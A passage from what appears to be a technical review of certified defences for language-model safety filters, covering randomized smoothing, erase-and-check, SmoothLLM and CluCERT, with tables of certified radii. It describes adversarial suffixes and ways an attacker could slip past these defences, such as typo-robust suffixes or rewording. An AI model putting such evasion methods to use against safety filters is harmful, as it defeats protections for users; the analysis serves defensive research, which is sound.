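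Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by prompting the chat model to answer "safe" whenever a request is unclear or not explicitly harmful. They report no false alarms on ordinary requests from several collections, including maths problems, exam questions and general-knowledge questions. Few of these are likely to be one or two words away from a harmful request, so the result gives little evidence of how often the filter blocks people who ask about poisons, weapons or break-ins for legitimate reasons. A low threshold is most likely to block their requests.

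The threshold also means that the filter needs a lot of computation. If an adversary has reduced the share of harmful-looking copies to exactly τ, the filter has to check about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of finding one that looks harmful. With 100 copies, the chance is below half a percent. Chen and colleagues say that users need only a constant number of runs once the developer has certified the filter, but at this threshold the constant has to be very large. They acknowledge elsewhere that the number of samples limits practical use.

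### When a larger radius is a mistake

"How to make a bomb" becomes harmless if one word changes to "cake", so the correct radius for this request is zero.

Chen and colleagues define K(x) as the smallest number of word changes that alters the correct verdict on x. No certificate should exceed K(x) − 1, because a larger one would guarantee a wrong answer on some text within the radius. This limit, which they call the human bound, averages 2.12 tokens on the AdvBench requests. GPT-4o's certificates average 2.00 and 2.02, close to the bound. A newer model could raise the average only slightly on these requests without also flagging harmless ones.

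With masking noise, an ideal filter's certificate would end exactly where the meaning of the text may change. Suppose f flags a copy exactly when at least one of K harmful words is visible. Then p_A = 1 − β^K, and the bound after r changes is β^r − β^K. With β = 0.1 and K up to 5, the bound is above τ at r = K − 1 and zero at r = K, where the changes may have replaced every harmful word.

A filter that guesses missing words can exceed that ceiling. When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies instead of the diffusion model, the average radius with Llama-3-8B as the filter rose from 1.82 to 2.76, above the ceiling of 2.12. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of GPT-4o's skill. Their count of K does not account for grammar, so some of the changes counted as making a request harmless would also make it ungrammatical, and GPT-4o would not write ungrammatical text when filling the gaps.

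If the ceiling is right, though, the larger radius means that the filter provably flags some harmless requests. The repair prompt could contribute, since its only worked example fills in a masked sentence to make a request for a bomb tutorial. The article gives no separate false-alarm figure for this repair model, so the increase in radius from 1.82 to 2.76 can't count as an improvement. The ceiling applies to each request separately, so some requests can have too large a radius even when the average radius is below the ceiling.

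The certificates can instead be much too small for longer requests. Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times within one prompt, so an adversary would have to change every repetition. The table gives the average radii for masking with Llama-3-8B.

| Repetitions | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 8.36 |
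| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 14.6 |

At β = 0.1 the radius levels off just below four, the largest value that the threshold allows. Heavier masking helps here because the repeated requests contain enough harmful words that some remain unmasked.

### Certificates against appended text

Chen and colleagues certify a filter against suffixes of limited length by padding the request with 50 arbitrary tokens and applying noise only after the first k tokens. A deployed filter would have to choose k without knowing where the original request ends. The table gives the average certified suffix length with Llama-3-8B as the filter. Lengths for character noise are again in characters.

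| β | Masking | Uniform noise | Character noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 2.93 |
| 0.25 | 6.57 | 6.41 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 12.35 | 11.47 | 7.13 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

The article's abstract attributes the figure of 6.41 to GPT-4o, but its tables list it under Llama-3-8B. The appendix's threshold for β = 0.25 is also inconsistent with the average of 6.57 certified tokens. The threshold is given as τ = 0.00046, ten times the value for β = 0.1. Since 0.25⁶ is about 0.00024, which is below that threshold, masking could certify at most five tokens. With τ = 0.000046, the limit would be seven. Either the printed threshold is wrong or the suffix experiment used a lower one.

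As β approaches 1, the noise erases all information about the suffix, and the filter's output depends only on the protected part. The certified length becomes unlimited, which is too long because even a short suffix can withdraw the request. Chen and colleagues advise taking the smallest certified length over all suffix lengths. A defence that always deletes the last two tokens would handle every two-token suffix, but it would cut into the request if the adversary added only one token.

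### Erase-and-check

Erasing the suffix would be enough if the filter knew how long it was. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, solve this by trying every length up to a limit d. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows for suffixes:

1. Run the safety filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and continue until d tokens are gone.
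3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

If the adversary appended at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so a filter that flags the original request will also flag the altered prompt. The proof doesn't use noise, voting or likelihood ratios, and the guarantee holds with certainty if the filter is deterministic. If the filter is random, the probability of catching the altered prompt is at least the probability that the filter flags the original.

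Certified accuracy is thus the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. On AdvBench it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned DistilBERT on requests from the same collection, so its accuracy on other kinds of harmful request may be lower. The certificate does not cover an adversary who rewords the request, because none of the versions the filter checks then contains the original wording.

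The procedure also handles text inserted in the middle, but this requires more filter calls. The numbers below are for a prompt of 50 tokens, including the adversary's tokens.

| Where the adversary may add tokens | What the procedure erases | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| at the end, up to 20 | the last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| in one block anywhere, up to 20 | every block of 1 to 20 tokens | 811 |
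| at any positions, up to 3 | every set of 1 to 3 tokens | 20,876 |
| at any positions, up to 20 | every set of 1 to 20 tokens | about 10¹⁴ |

With k separate blocks, the number of calls grows as (nd)^k. Covering suffixes therefore takes few calls, while covering scattered insertions is practical only for very small d.

Each extra call also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt with probability 0.1%, independently, 21 calls would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 811 calls would block about 56%. Real errors are not independent, because the versions overlap, so the increase should be smaller. Kumar and colleagues included shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data so that it would classify them as safe too. For suffixes with d = 20, the procedure blocked 3% of unattacked safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with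 DistilBERT.

The guarantee itself causes some false alarms. Erase-and-check must flag any text that consists of a recognised harmful request followed by at most d tokens, even if those tokens withdraw the request. Kumar and colleagues do not certify safe prompts because, they argue, users have no reason to make their own prompts look harmful. This is reasonable for attacks, but users can still write such prompts innocently, for example when they quote a harmful request and ask why it is dangerous.

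To save time, a variant called RandEC checks only a random selection of the versions. It detected more than 90% of attacked prompts while checking 30% of the versions. But the selection includes the original request only 30% of the time, so the proof guarantees detection with a probability of just 0.3. The measured rate is higher because other versions often look harmful too.

### The assumption behind SmoothLLM's guarantee

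*SmoothLLM* (2023) protects the model's reply without a separate filter. It randomly changes characters in N copies of a prompt, gets the model's reply to each copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the attack has worked. The published guarantee applies to a prompt made of a harmful request and an adversarial suffix, and assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed.

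If a random copy changes at least k suffix characters with probability s, the vote goes the right way with probability

Σ C(N, t) s^t (1 − s)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The vote's success depends heavily on k. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, half of them in the suffix, and each copy replaces 20 characters at random positions. If k = 5, s is about 0.996 and a vote among ten copies almost always stops the attack, but if k = 16, s is about 0.004 and the vote almost never stops it. The formula is correct in both cases, but k is a property of the adversary's suffix, so the defender can't choose it.

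The evidence for the assumption is that suffixes produced by automated search usually stop working after small character changes. This makes the defence plausible against those suffixes, but an adversary who knows about it has good reason to look for one that still works after typing errors, such as an ordinary sentence. Chen and colleagues object that the assumption already implies the robustness it is used to prove. Their own certificate for character noise covers fewer than four characters on average, but it holds for whatever the adversary writes.

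*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the guarantee with the same assumption, while *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes that assumption. It calls a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more characters have changed. At worst, this multiplies s by 1 − ε. In the example with k = 5, an ε of 0.1 reduces s to about 0.896, and ten copies still stop the attack more than 99.9% of the time. The relaxed assumption is more realistic because it allows for suffixes that occasionally work despite the changes. But one can measure ε only on known suffixes, so the result is still a prediction about attacks that resemble them.

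Failed attacks on randomized filters are also weak evidence about the worst case. Chen and colleagues' attack with 20-token suffixes failed against masking at least 80% of the time, but they note that a plain instruction not to answer would fit in 20 tokens.

### Self-denoising and CluCERT

SelfDenoise (Ji et al., 2024) masks words and has the language model fill the gaps before it classifies the text. As with other repair models, the masking bound still applies as long as the model receives only the masked copy.

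*CluCERT* criticises SelfDenoise for not checking whether the filled-in words preserve the meaning. Bad replacements lower p_A and shrink the radius, but they can't make the certificate false. The steps CluCERT adds to improve the copies are more likely to invalidate the proof.

The method first has a language model rank the words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. The certified radius counts changes to this shortened text, but an adversary changes the full text, and one new word there could alter the ranking and replace several of the words that remain. A radius of three in the shortened text therefore does not guarantee robustness to three changes in the original.

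CluCERT then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and similar sources. CluCERT claims in its proof that x and x' produce the same copy whenever all the changed words are among those replaced. This would be true if the replacements depended only on the words left in place, but a synonym also depends on the word it replaces. If the adversary has changed "good" to "terrible", the synonyms for the two inputs come from different lists, so the copies can differ even when every changed word is replaced.

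The next step groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. Suppose 60% of the copies of x form one group, all labelled c, and the other 40% form a second group with another label. The filtered vote is then unanimous for c. If the adversary can move 11% of all copies from the first group to the second, the second becomes the largest, and the filtered vote is unanimous against c. CluCERT's condition would still certify x, because it requires a lead of only 0.22 and the filtered lead is 1.

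The theorem that clustering enlarges the radius does not address this, because it assumes that clustering raises c's share and lowers every other label's. The confidence limit has a similar flaw, since it treats the selected copies as independent draws although the selection depends on the whole sample. CluCERT also reduces the adversary's influence by a factor γ. The proof defines γ as a worst case over all permitted changes, but the program replaces it with an estimate of p_A, as RanMASK does with its extra factor.

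The reported radii are therefore not proven guarantees for the original texts. The table gives the averages with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, 1,000 copies per text and 95% confidence. All methods work on the shortened texts.

| Texts | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT without clustering | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.51 |
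| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds only 0.07 to 0.13 words. The synonym step makes the method about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because it doesn't need a language model to fill the gaps. CluCERT also did better under two actual attacks. On AG News, for example, one of them succeeded on 29.8% of texts with CluCERT, 34.4% with SelfDenoise and 47.1% with RanMASK. None of the experiments certify a safety filter.

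On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a larger certified radius would not be an improvement even if the proof were sound. A certificate against any one-word change would guarantee that the model gives the same answer when "three apples" becomes "four apples", even though the correct answer would usually change.
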